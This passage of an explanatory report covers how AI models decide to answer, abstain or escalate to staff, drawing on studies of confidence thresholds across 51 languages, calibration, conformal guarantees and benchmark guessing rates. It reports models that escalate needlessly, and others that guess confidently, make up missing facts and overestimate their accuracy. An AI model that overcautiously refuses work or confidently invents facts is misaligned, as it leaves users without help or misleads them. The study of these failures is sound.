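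Jones and colleagues picked datasets with known weaknesses and used models that are now old, so we can't use their results to estimate how often this happens in current products. But confident errors still occur. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each option on a list. When Jev classified empathy in peer-support conversations, 78% of its answers had a confidence of at least 0.9, but only 38.3% of those were right, compared with 37.1% of all its answers. A 0.9 threshold would have let through about three quarters of its errors.

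### One threshold for 51 languages

In October 2026, Yao and colleagues tested three commercial services of the same type as Jev, from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. They took 1,000 requests from MASSIVE, a public collection with each request in 51 languages, and used the services to identify which of 59 things the user wanted, such as setting an alarm. One request was for the time. OpenAI's model identified it correctly with a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese. With a threshold of 0.9, the machine would have answered only the English speaker.

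The team set the main measure before collecting the data. It used only requests that the service got right in both English and the other language, so any difference on these requests is a difference in confidence alone.

| | OpenAI gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| English answered more often, when right in both languages | 11.2 points | 11.7 points | 8.6 points |
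| Coverage in English | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Lowest coverage | 27% (Javanese) | 33% (Tamil) | 48% (Welsh) |
| Highest selective error in any language | 8.1% | 7.0% | 8.2% |

English had the highest coverage in all three services. This is partly because the services were more accurate in English, but English still led by 6.9 to 9.0 points on average after the researchers adjusted every language to the same accuracy. Translation doesn't fully explain the gap either. A separate check used 622 requests that native speakers had written in 16 African languages and that people had translated into English. The services answered the English translations 25.0 to 33.4 points more often than the originals, again counting only requests they got right in both.

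The harm here is almost the reverse of silent failure. Speakers of other languages wait for a person more often than they need to, but they know they are waiting, and the operator has a record of the case. The study didn't measure how long they wait or whether anyone resolves their cases.

The same model with the same threshold produced many more silent errors on a harder task. gpt-6-luna received 300 pairs of sentences in each of 15 languages and had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. In Urdu, the model answered 140 of them and got 40 wrong, a selective error of 29%. In English, it answered 205 and got 23 wrong, or 11%. Wrong answers also made up a larger share of all 300 pairs in Urdu (13%, against 8% in English). An operator who had tested only the simple requests would have concluded that the threshold kept errors low in every language.

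### Why calibration doesn't reveal the gap

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

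For gpt-6-luna on the simple requests, expected calibration error (ECE) in every other language was within 1.8 points of English, and the team detected no significant difference. But coverage was up to 32 points lower than in English. On one of the other two services, ECE was detectably worse than in English for one language, and coverage was detectably lower for 44. On the other, ECE was detectably worse for six languages, and coverage was detectably lower for 47.

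A confidence threshold can treat two groups differently even when the model's accuracy and calibration error are the same for both. Suppose that in one language, half of a model's answers have 95% confidence and are right 95% of the time, while the other half have 65% confidence and are right 65% of the time. In another language, every answer has 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. Accuracy is 80% and expected calibration error (ECE) is zero in both languages. With a threshold of 90%, the system answers half the cases in the first language and none in the second.

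In the second language in this example, no threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones, because every answer gets the same score. Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *Does System One Transfer?*, when they tested whether Jev could identify the sentiment or emotion in three sets of sentences in Indonesian and in regional languages such as Javanese and Buginese. They had predicted that calibration would be worse in the regional languages, but it was better on two of the sets and not significantly different on the third, because Jev's confidence fell roughly in step with its accuracy.

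Jev's scores did seem less useful for choosing which answers to hold back in the regional languages than in Indonesian. The researchers ranked the answers by confidence, computed the error rate among the k most confident for every k, and averaged these rates. The average, called the area under the risk-coverage curve, was 0.039 to 0.090 higher in the regional languages on all three sets. Fadli and colleagues conclude that a threshold removes fewer errors per abstention in those languages. But the measure also rises when a model makes more errors overall, as Jev did in many of these languages, so some of the increase may reflect lower accuracy rather than worse ranking.

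Calibration isn't always worse on a less common variety of English. Ibrahim and Zaki predicted that Jev would be poorly calibrated on a task about Indian English and found the opposite. Its ECE was 0.063, compared with a median of 0.157 on seven similar tasks, and was the lowest among the 22 models they compared. Of the answers with at least 0.9 confidence, 92.2% were right. This was one test with 266 items, and identifying features of a dialect is different from advising someone who writes in it. Still, together with the result on empathy, it suggests that operators can't guess where confidence will be unreliable and have to check each task and group.

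Even perfectly calibrated confidence scores would leave some people unprotected. In the earlier example of the 62-year-old woman who didn't give her age, "no" was right for nine in ten people who sent the same message. A calibrated score for that answer is 0.9, which meets a threshold of 0.9, so the assistant would give her the wrong answer without escalating.

### Separate thresholds for each group

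Chow's rule minimises the total cost across all cases, so a group that makes up 2% of them has little influence on it. Narasimhan and colleagues studied what changes if each of K groups counts equally. The quantity to minimise becomes

(1/K) × sum over groups of P(wrong, given answered and in the group) + c × P(abstained).

They proved that a single cut-off on the top probability is then not the best rule in general. The best rule gives different weights to different options, and its threshold varies from case to case. Chow's rule left a much higher error rate for rare categories than for common ones on a collection of photographs in which some categories had 20 or fewer training examples. A method based on the new rule narrowed the gap. The groups in this work are sets of right answers, such as rare diseases, so the result doesn't directly cover groups of users such as second-language speakers.

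A simpler remedy for groups of users is to give each group its own threshold. Yao and colleagues tried this by choosing, for each language, the lowest threshold that kept selective error within 5% on a random half of the 1,000 requests, then applying it to the other half. English coverage was still 17.3 to 18.9 points above the average of the other languages. Separate thresholds can equalise the error rate, but they can't improve how well a model's confidence scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

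They didn't reliably hold the error rate at 5% either. Selective error on the second half averaged 5.1% to 5.2%, but it exceeded 5% in about half of the individual tests. The procedure picks the lowest threshold that passes on the sample, so chance puts the error above 5% about as often as below it.

A more cautious method accepts a threshold only if the sample shows, with 90% confidence, that the true selective error is at most 5%. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in n answered cases would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 10% at n = 45. The method therefore needs at least 45 labelled cases that the system would answer, even if it got all of them right, and many more if it got a few wrong. The table shows how often the method found an acceptable threshold for a language.

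| Labels per language | OpenAI gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2% | 30% | 27% |
| 300 | 11% | 63% | 55% |
| 500 | 18% | 87% | 78% |

Collecting 300 labels for each of 51 languages takes 15,300 labels. If a group makes up 2% of traffic and the operator can't pick it out in advance, the operator would have to check about 15,000 random cases to find 300 from that group alone.

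### Translating the message first

An operator can also translate each message into English before classifying it. When Yao and colleagues did this with a language model, the gap on requests classified correctly in both languages shrank from 8.6–11.7 points to 0.8–1.4. The improvement was about as large for the half of the translations that least resembled the original English requests, so recovering the original wording probably doesn't explain it. With separate thresholds aimed at 5% selective error, English still led by 6.7 to 13.7 points.

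Translation also increased the number of wrong answers that reached Swahili speakers. Multiplying coverage by selective error gives the share of all requests that the system answered wrongly:

| | Swahili coverage, before → after | Wrong answers per 100 Swahili requests, before → after | Wrong answers per 100 English requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gpt-6-luna | 36% → 58% | 2.1 → 4.1 | 3.0 |
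| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 41% → 72% | 2.1 → 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Perplexity Decider | 48% → 76% | 1.9 → 4.6 | 2.8 |

Many more people got a right answer immediately, which may well be worth the extra errors. But an operator that tracked only coverage would see the improvement and miss the rise in silent failures.

Poor translation can lower accuracy. In the Indonesian study, an older translation model did so for Jev in 6 of 13 comparisons. It raised accuracy by 11.7 points in Buginese because Jev handled Buginese so poorly without it. Translation also can't help users who are atypical because of their circumstances rather than their language.

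### Training the model differently

If thresholds widen existing gaps between groups, closing those gaps first should help. Jones and colleagues tested this with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), a training method that minimises error on whichever group currently has the highest error, instead of minimising average error. The resulting models had similar accuracy across groups without a threshold, and raising the threshold consistently improved the worst group's accuracy. Small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

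Bu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, aimed at the confidence score itself. Sufficiency means that once we know the features the model extracts from a case, learning the person's group tells us nothing more about the right answer. It makes possible a score that is calibrated within every group:

P(the answer is yes, given a score of r and membership of group g) = r, for every group g.

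Raising the confidence threshold provably never lowers any group's accuracy if a given score indicates the same chance of a correct answer in every group. This is because the threshold then removes each group's least reliable answers first.

To approximate sufficiency, they added a training penalty that grows when a model fitted to one group predicts better for that group than a model fitted to another. They then measured the remaining gap in precision (the share of "yes" predictions that are right) between two groups across all levels of coverage.

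| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Sufficiency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income from census data) | 0.220 | 0.116 | 0.021 |
| CelebA | 0.094 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| CivilComments | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| CheXpert-device | 0.064 | 0.080 | 0.031 |

The penalty also lowered overall performance on Adult, from 0.931 to 0.887 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The team had removed all but 50 of the high earners of one sex from that dataset. Overall performance improved on the other three datasets. Group DRO widened the gap on CheXpert-device, so its success in the earlier study depended partly on which groups and which measure the researchers used.

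Both methods need a group label for every training example, which few operators of public assistants have, and access to the training process, which customers of a commercial model lack. Calibration within each group doesn't equalise coverage, because a group whose cases are harder for the model will have lower scores, and more of its cases will go to a person.

### What a conformal guarantee promises

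Conformal prediction offers something that sounds stronger, a mathematical guarantee. Instead of one answer, it gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Mariya describes the usual procedure for multiple-choice questions:

1. Take m labelled cases and, for each, compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
2. Sort these numbers from smallest to largest and find the one at position (m + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. With 99 cases, it's the 90th. Call it q.
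3. For a new case, include every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

An assistant can then answer when the set contains one option and escalate otherwise. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, as long as new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones, in no special order.

But the 90% hit rate is an average over all users. (Researchers call this rate coverage, a term they also use for the share of cases the system answers.) If atypical users make up 2% of cases, the sets could contain the right answer for 90.8% of typical users and only 50% of atypical ones, and the overall hit rate would still be 90%. Vangala and Navya, cited by Yao and colleagues, set one conformal threshold for texts in several African languages. The hit rate met its 90% target on average but was only 77.5% for Somali. Separate thresholds, with 100 to 200 labels per language, fixed this.

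The guarantee also sets no separate limit on errors among the cases that the assistant answers. In 1,000 cases with a 90% hit rate, the right option is missing from about 100 sets. Suppose 300 of the sets contain a single option and all 100 misses are among them. The assistant then gives 300 answers, a third of them wrong, and the guarantee still holds.

A weak model can meet the target by including almost every answer option in its sets. Mariya tested two small models on medical questions in English and Arabic, and the hit rate was always within 0.6 points of the target. To reach 90%, the sets had to include an average of 63% of the options for Qwen in English and 89% for Jais, a model adapted for Arabic, in Arabic. Two thirds of the Jais sets in Arabic contained every option. The English and Arabic questions came from different exams, so Mariya doesn't attribute the difference to language.

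Separate conformal thresholds have a similar effect on coverage. When Yao and colleagues applied them to gpt-6-luna, every language reached the 90% hit rate on average, but the gap in the share of single-option sets between English and the lowest language grew from 30 to 51 percentage points. Part of the increase came from how the service rounds its probabilities.

Casacuberta and Kanade, in *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention*, designed a method that covers many groups at once, including overlapping ones, so that someone can count both as disabled and as a second-language speaker. It also limits needless abstention. Within each group, the system abstains at most slightly more often than the best rule from a chosen family would for that group alone. The method works for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers tested it on synthetic data. Its guarantee for a group is

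hit rate ≥ 1 − ε / (the group's share of all cases),

where ε is an error allowance that the designer picks. With an allowance of 0.01, a group that makes up half of all cases has a guaranteed hit rate of 98%, but a group that makes up 2% is guaranteed only 50%. Promising the smaller group 90% would take an allowance of 0.002, and a smaller allowance makes the system harder to train. The operator also has to list the groups in advance, so the method promises nothing specific to a group that nobody has thought of, and finding such groups is a separate problem.

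## How language models decide to answer, abstain or escalate

The services in the 51-language test attach a probability to each option on a fixed list, but an assistant that writes its own replies needs another measure of confidence. Developers usually base it on the probabilities of the words in the answer, the agreement among several answers to the same question, or the model's stated confidence. All three measures can be high when the model is wrong about an unusual case.

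### Where a confidence score comes from

**Token probabilities.** A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, combine these probabilities into a score for an answer of n tokens:

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where each p is the probability of the likeliest token at that step. The nth root stops long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. A three-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 scores about 0.88.

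The score measures how predictable the wording is, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is true. A correct answer can score low because the model splits its probability between phrasings such as "you don't qualify" and "you aren't eligible", while a wrong answer can score high if similar messages usually lead to it. The 62-year-old woman who asked about food assistance without giving her age wrote much the same message as younger people on the same income, so "no" would probably score high for her too.

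**Agreement.** Language models normally pick their words with some randomness, so developers can ask the same question ten times and count how often the answers match. This is a good way to detect guessing, because a model that picked evenly among four options would give ten identical answers only about four times in a million. It is not a reliable way to detect a wrong answer that the model gives consistently. A model that gives one particular wrong answer 95% of the time will give it all ten times in 60% of trials (0.95¹⁰). In the Medicaid test described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave another state's income limit both times it was asked.

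**Stated confidence.** Developers can also have the model state its confidence as a percentage, but the evidence on how well this works is mixed. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) cites work from 2023 in which stated confidence was sometimes more useful than token probabilities. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that found it limited and slow to carry over to new tasks.

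These scores share a weakness because each comes from the same model as the answer. If a model has never learned that the gross income limit doesn't apply to people over 60, that gap produces the wrong answer without lowering the model's confidence.

### When escalating is cheaper than answering

Chow's rule, described earlier, sets the cost of an error at 1. With separate costs, c_w for a wrong answer and c_e for passing a case to staff, an answer with probability p of being right costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, so escalating is cheaper when

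p < 1 − c_e / c_w.

If one error does as much harm as 20 escalations, the threshold is 1 − 1/20, or 95%.

The assistant in the first section was wrong for 3% of typical users and 30% of atypical ones. With one escalation as the unit of cost, the rule gives:

| | True chance of being right | Average cost of answering | Cost of escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical case | 97% | 0.6 | 1 |
| Atypical case | 70% | 6 | 1 |

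The assistant should answer the typical cases and escalate the atypical ones. But if it can't tell them apart and estimates a 97% chance of being right on both, it will calculate an expected loss of 0.6 units per answer and answer them all. Answering the 2,000 atypical cases leads to a loss of 12,000 units. Escalating them would have reduced that to 2,000 and raised the escalation rate from 1% to just under 3%.

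Good calibration on average would not have prevented this. If the assistant reported its overall accuracy, 96.46%, as its confidence in every case, it would be perfectly calibrated, and every case would still exceed the 95% threshold.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the estimate always raises the expected cost, and a larger bias raises it more. Overestimating by some amount has the same effect as lowering the threshold by that amount. For the atypical cases, the estimate is 27 points too high, so the 95% threshold works like a 68% threshold.

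The rule also assumes that staff always resolve the case correctly. If they get a share e of escalated cases wrong, escalating costs c_e + e × c_w, and the threshold falls to 1 − e − c_e / c_w. A 5% staff error rate would lower it from 95% to 90%.

### The thresholds that models apply in practice

Many assistants have no explicit threshold for escalation. The developers write an instruction such as "pass the case to a colleague if you are unsure", and the model decides what counts as unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this implicit threshold in eight models.

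The experiments used large records of human decisions on four topics: whether guests cancelled hotel bookings, whether a lender approved loans, whether people rated Wikipedia comments as toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. In each trial, the model read a case and predicted the decision. It then saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. A prediction counted as right if it matched the record. Most trials also included a hint about how reliable a prediction would be, for instance that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.

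The researchers compared cases with different hints to measure how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy. They fitted a straight line to the results and took the accuracy at which the model escalated half the time as its implicit threshold. The last column below, calculated by rearranging the cost rule, shows how many times as bad as an escalation an error would have to be for that threshold to be right.

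| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 escalations |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if its predictions were always right. For an office where one error does as much harm as 20 escalations, six of these models would answer too often and the other two would escalate far too often. Model size doesn't predict caution, since the larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one but the larger GPT-5 model is less so. The figures are rough because some models' escalation rates went up and down as accuracy rose.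 None of the eight is among the leading models of late 2026.

The researchers then removed the hints, so each model had to rely on its own estimate of its accuracy. They inferred that estimate by looking up the new escalation rate on the earlier line. For example, if a model escalated 30% of cases without a hint, and had escalated 30% with a hint of 85%, they took 85% as its estimate. This indirect method works only if the hint changes nothing except the model's estimate.

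The models estimated their accuracy separately for groups of cases that shared a feature, such as a high credit score, and overestimated it in 201 of 304 combinations of model and group (66%). Average estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. Mixtral was the most overconfident model but also one of the most reluctant to act, so an operator can't infer a model's caution from its confidence or the other way round.

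GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But its estimates were up to 38 points too low on groups of loan applications and up to 27 points too high on groups of Wikipedia comments, and an operator who checked only the average would have missed these errors.

Models can be cautious when a question looks difficult. In a further test on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, the six models tested escalated between 68% and 100% of the time, with or without a hint. Unlike a dilemma about who should die, which is obviously contentious, a question about food assistance from a 62-year-old looks routine.

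### Training a model to follow the rule

Developers can tell a model how bad a wrong answer is compared with escalating. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad, which means a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. They also had the models reason longer before deciding. The table shows how often each model made the better choice under that ratio.

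| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the cost | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

More reasoning alone did not improve Qwen's decisions. Its predictions improved, but it also escalated less, and the two effects cancelled out. Even with both changes, Qwen made the wrong choice in roughly one case in five, and GPT-5-mini in roughly one in eight. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, so these figures are less certain than the others.

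Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the desired behaviour, worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error, and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model made the lower-cost choice in 98% to 100% of cases, including on film preferences, which it had not seen in training.

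This success depended on the hint. When the researchers removed it, the model made up an accuracy figure, typically between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with the wrong number. Across a range of error penalties, it made the choice with the lower expected loss about 84% of the time. At a penalty of four, where the choice depends heavily on the exact accuracy, it did so only 48% to 68% of the time.

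Trustworthy figures are rarely available for atypical cases. The experiment's hints came from thousands of recorded outcomes for people who shared a feature. An operator with such records for an unusual group would already know that the assistant served it badly. More often, any available figure will describe a broader group in which the unusual people are a small minority.

Even an accurate confidence estimate may lead to a poor decision. In the food assistance example, "no" was right for nine out of ten people who sent the same message. At 90% confidence, the rule with a 95% threshold escalates all ten, for a total loss of 10 units, because answering all ten would result in a loss of 20. Asking each person's age would result in a far smaller loss than either. The rule compares only answering and escalating, but when a fact is missing, the best choice is often to ask for it.

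### Questions with something missing

*AbstentionBench* tests whether models abstain when they can't give a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues gathered 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and some leave out a necessary fact. For example, a dog owner says the vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The researchers created more questions with missing facts by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

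One definition of abstention covers any reply that refuses, expresses uncertainty, adds a caveat or points out missing information. This is broader than escalation to a human. If a deployed assistant added "this may depend on your circumstances", its reply would count as an abstention, but the operator's records would still show an ordinary closed session.

The team tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all several generations old by late 2026. The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from nearly 100% on a set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical set. Larger models were hardly better, and Llama 3.1 abstained about as often with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as with 405 billion. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged which replies were abstentions. It was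 right on 88% of the replies that people checked, so small differences between models mean little.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them abstain less. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. When a question lacked a fact needed to answer it, the reasoning models often made one up and calculated with it. Letting one of them reason for longer helped it solve more of the answerable problems, but its abstention stayed flat on one dataset and got worse on another. This evidence is limited, because the average covers only two pairs of models and changing how much o1 reasoned gave mixed results.

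The likely cause is the way developers reward models during training. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess pays whenever it has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses k points, a guess pays only when

p − k × (1 − p) > 0, which means p > k / (1 + k).

A wrong answer would have to lose 19 points to make 95% the break-even point. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training with rewards for checkable answers makes models more inclined to sound definite, although they did not test this directly. They found that abstention fell during this training in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage. Its abstention on questions with missing context had already dropped sharply during fine-tuning on example answers, perhaps because few of the examples lacked context.

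An instruction describing when not to answer made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without many more needless refusals. Any operator can add such an instruction, but the researchers doubt that it fixes the underlying problem.

### Turning doubt into an abstention

The reasoning models in *AbstentionBench* often wrote down doubts before giving a confident answer. Liu and colleagues studied this in five open reasoning models, using mathematics problems that were missing information or made no sense. The instructions explicitly allowed "I don't know", but the models gave that reply to only 17% to 54% of the problems. Otherwise, they either made up a detail, such as a $9.99 handling charge that the problem never mentioned, or repeated their reasoning until they reached the length limit.

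The researchers then interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an answer. For more than half of the problems on which a model had reasoned in circles, it could correctly reply "I don't know" at one of these points. They also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it works. By the end of the reasoning, the classifier usually distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems with an accuracy of more than 80%.

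This gives developers another source of confidence, one that doesn't depend on what the model writes. Liu and colleagues used it to monitor the reasoning and steer the model towards abstaining when the signal was strong. Abstention on the unanswerable problems rose to between 61% and 78%, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 points. The method needs access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models normally lack.

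Changing the training reward can also undo some of the damage. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) first confirmed the problem in newer models from six families. Even when warned that information might be missing, the reasoning versions did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, whereas the ordinary versions did better on the unanswerable ones. Yet the reasoning versions needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information.

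The team therefore rewarded models for stopping once they had found it. For a chain of n sentences in which sentence k is the first to mention missing information, the reward is

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k) / n.

A model that spots the gap in sentence 10 of its reasoning, continues to sentence 40 and then correctly abstains receives a reward of 0.625. If it stops at sentence 12, it receives about 0.92. Training four small models this way raised abstention by 17.5 percentage points on average (the paper's abstract gives 14.7%) and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 3 points. A simpler reward for correct responses, including correct abstentions, also raised abstention, with a similar loss of accuracy. The harm therefore seems to come from what developers reward, and reasoning itself need not cause it.

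These results may not extend to public assistants. The four models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the test questions came from the same collections as the training questions. A model can learn to spot a deleted number in a school mathematics problem without learning that age matters to a benefit claim.

### How often leading models guess

More recent figures exist for questions of fact. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* covers business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, and is the work of a firm that compares AI models. It has 3,000 questions with no options to choose from, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which is really a rate of guessing:

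guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

A model that never guesses scores 0%, and one that gives a wrong answer whenever it lacks the right one scores 100%. The October and November figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), respectively.

| Model | Reported | Guessing rate |
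|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 28 October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 28 October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 28 October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra (maximum effort) | 28 October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (maximum effort) | 17 November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 17 November 2026 | 59% |

Leading models can therefore abstain when they lack a fact, but most of those in the table guess at least half the time. The newest OpenAI model guesses more than its predecessor, so operators can't assume that an upgrade will reduce guessing. Both Gemini models were available only to selected users in October.

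The guessing rate excludes the questions that a model gets right, so it is not an error rate. For three of the models, the firm also published accuracy or a net score (right answers minus wrong ones), which is enough to estimate the outcomes per 100 questions. The last two columns apply the cost rule, treating every partial answer or refusal as an escalation.

| | Right | Wrong | Neither | Cost if an error costs 2 escalations | Cost if an error costs 20 |
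|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2.1 | 49.9 | 54 | 92 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4.6 | 37.4 | 47 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 53 | 368 |

When errors do little harm, the three models perform about equally well. When one error is as bad as 20 escalations, Argon performs best by a wide margin, even though it gets the fewest questions right. The firm's own net score gives yet another ranking, with Carbon first, because it subtracts one point for a wrong answer. By the formula above, that penalty makes guessing worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Developers who tune a model for this score will make it answer far too readily for an office that needs that chance to be at least 95%.

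### Unusual users in these tests

A low guessing rate on AA-Omniscience is good evidence that a model abstains when it can't recall a fact. But each question is complete and has the same answer whoever asks it, so the test can't show whether a model makes wrong assumptions about the user, as in the food assistance example.

*AbstentionBench* comes closer because it includes questions with missing facts. However, its mathematics problems make no sense without the missing fact, whoever is asking. The woman's message has an answer that is right for most people who send it. If a test labelled it answerable, a model that asked for her age would lose marks for needless caution.

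The published results also don't separate users by group. An overall guessing rate of 11% could be the same for everyone, or much higher for questions in a second language or about a rare illness. Coverage at a single threshold differs widely between languages, so it is risky to assume that guessing is evenly spread.

Researchers could test this more directly by taking one ordinary message and describing ten people who might have sent it, nine for whom the usual answer is right and one for whom it is wrong. The assistant would receive the message without knowing who sent it, and could ask questions before answering. Researchers could then score its final decision with the cost rule, adding a small penalty for each question. An assistant that asked about age would score better than one that told all ten people "no" or one that sent all ten to staff.

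## What makes a handoff reach the people who need it

Passing a case to staff protects the user only if the rest of the handoff works too. For the 62-year-old woman who asked about food assistance without giving her age, five things have to happen:

1. Something triggers the assistant to pass her case on.
2. A member of staff receives the context, meaning what she wrote and what the assistant replied.
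3. She stays in the queue, or picks up when staff call back.
4. The member of staff asks her age and knows that the gross income limit doesn't apply to her.
5. The result goes back to the team that monitors the assistant, so that the next person like her gets a better answer.

The losses at each step compound. If each of the first four steps works for 90% of the people who reach it, 66% of those who need help get it. If the trigger catches only 10% of them and the other three steps still work for 90%, 7% get help.

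### Whom each trigger misses

| Trigger | Whom it misses |
|---|---|
| The user asks for a person | People who believe a wrong answer, or who can't find or use the route to staff |
| The model doubts its answer | People to whom it gives a confident wrong answer |
| A fixed rule fires on a topic or a missing fact | People in situations that nobody wrote a rule for |
| The system picks cases at random | Nearly everyone, because staff can take only a small share |

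Fixed rules have an advantage for atypical users because they don't depend on anyone noticing a problem. An operator could program the assistant to ask for the ages in a household whenever someone's income is above the gross limit, and to transfer the case if the user doesn't reply. That rule would catch the 62-year-old woman's case even though she had no doubts about the answer and the model's confidence in it was high. The drawback is that nine out of ten people would answer a question that made no difference to their case.

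*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service assistant in daily use. A language model chooses whether to answer, ask a question or hand the case to a person, while ordinary program code limits how often it can ask and enforces the handoff rules. But a language model also sorts each incoming message into one of seven categories, and later steps depend on that sorting. If it misreads an unusually worded message, the code may never apply the right rule.

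Sending randomly selected cases to staff protects few users. If an assistant gives 600 wrong answers to atypical users and sends a random 1% of its cases to staff, they will see about six of those answers. Random selection is useful instead for measuring the error rate.

Using several triggers together catches more errors than using one. If a trigger based on the model's uncertainty catches 20% of errors and fixed rules catch 25%, together they would miss 60% if their misses were independent (0.8 × 0.75). In practice they probably miss more. Household types that the rule-writers never considered are often rare in the training data too, so both triggers miss the same people.

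### Why a request button isn't enough

A user must suspect that an answer is wrong before they will ask for a person because of it. The 62-year-old woman had no reason to suspect an error, and the participants in Bean's experiment were poor at spotting a model's wrong suggestions.

Some people ask for a person before hearing any answer, which protects them even from mistakes they could not have spotted. This may be common. *A California city built a $50,000 AI for its 311 line* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that 93% of callers to Riverside's city services line chose a human over the optional AI. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a poll of 1,001 US adults in which more than half said they actively tried to get around chatbots.

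This protection comes from dislike of the machine, so it may shrink as assistants improve. In the same poll, 85% said they were likely to embrace an automated system that resolved their issue nine times out of ten. The flat "no" that misled the woman would meet that standard. (Parloa, a company that sells AI agents for customer service, commissioned the poll.)

### What staff receive, and what they send back

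A summary can pass the assistant's mistake on to the human. Suppose the assistant sends "single adult, income over the limit, not eligible". The summary is accurate but incomplete, and a busy adviser may well confirm the conclusion. The adviser would do better with the woman's own messages and a list of the facts nobody has asked her about.

Information often gets lost on the way back from the human as well. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) argue that when a person corrects an assistant's draft, organisations typically record the correction in chat threads and ticket comments, if they record it at all. They propose a standard format in which each correction includes the exact change and the reason for it. The format also distinguishes an assistant that chose not to decide from one that ran out of time. A monitoring team needs that distinction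 because only a deliberate abstention suggests that the assistant recognised a hard case. The format is a draft from a software company, Brightbeam AI, and its published tests check whether programs follow it, not whether users get better decisions.

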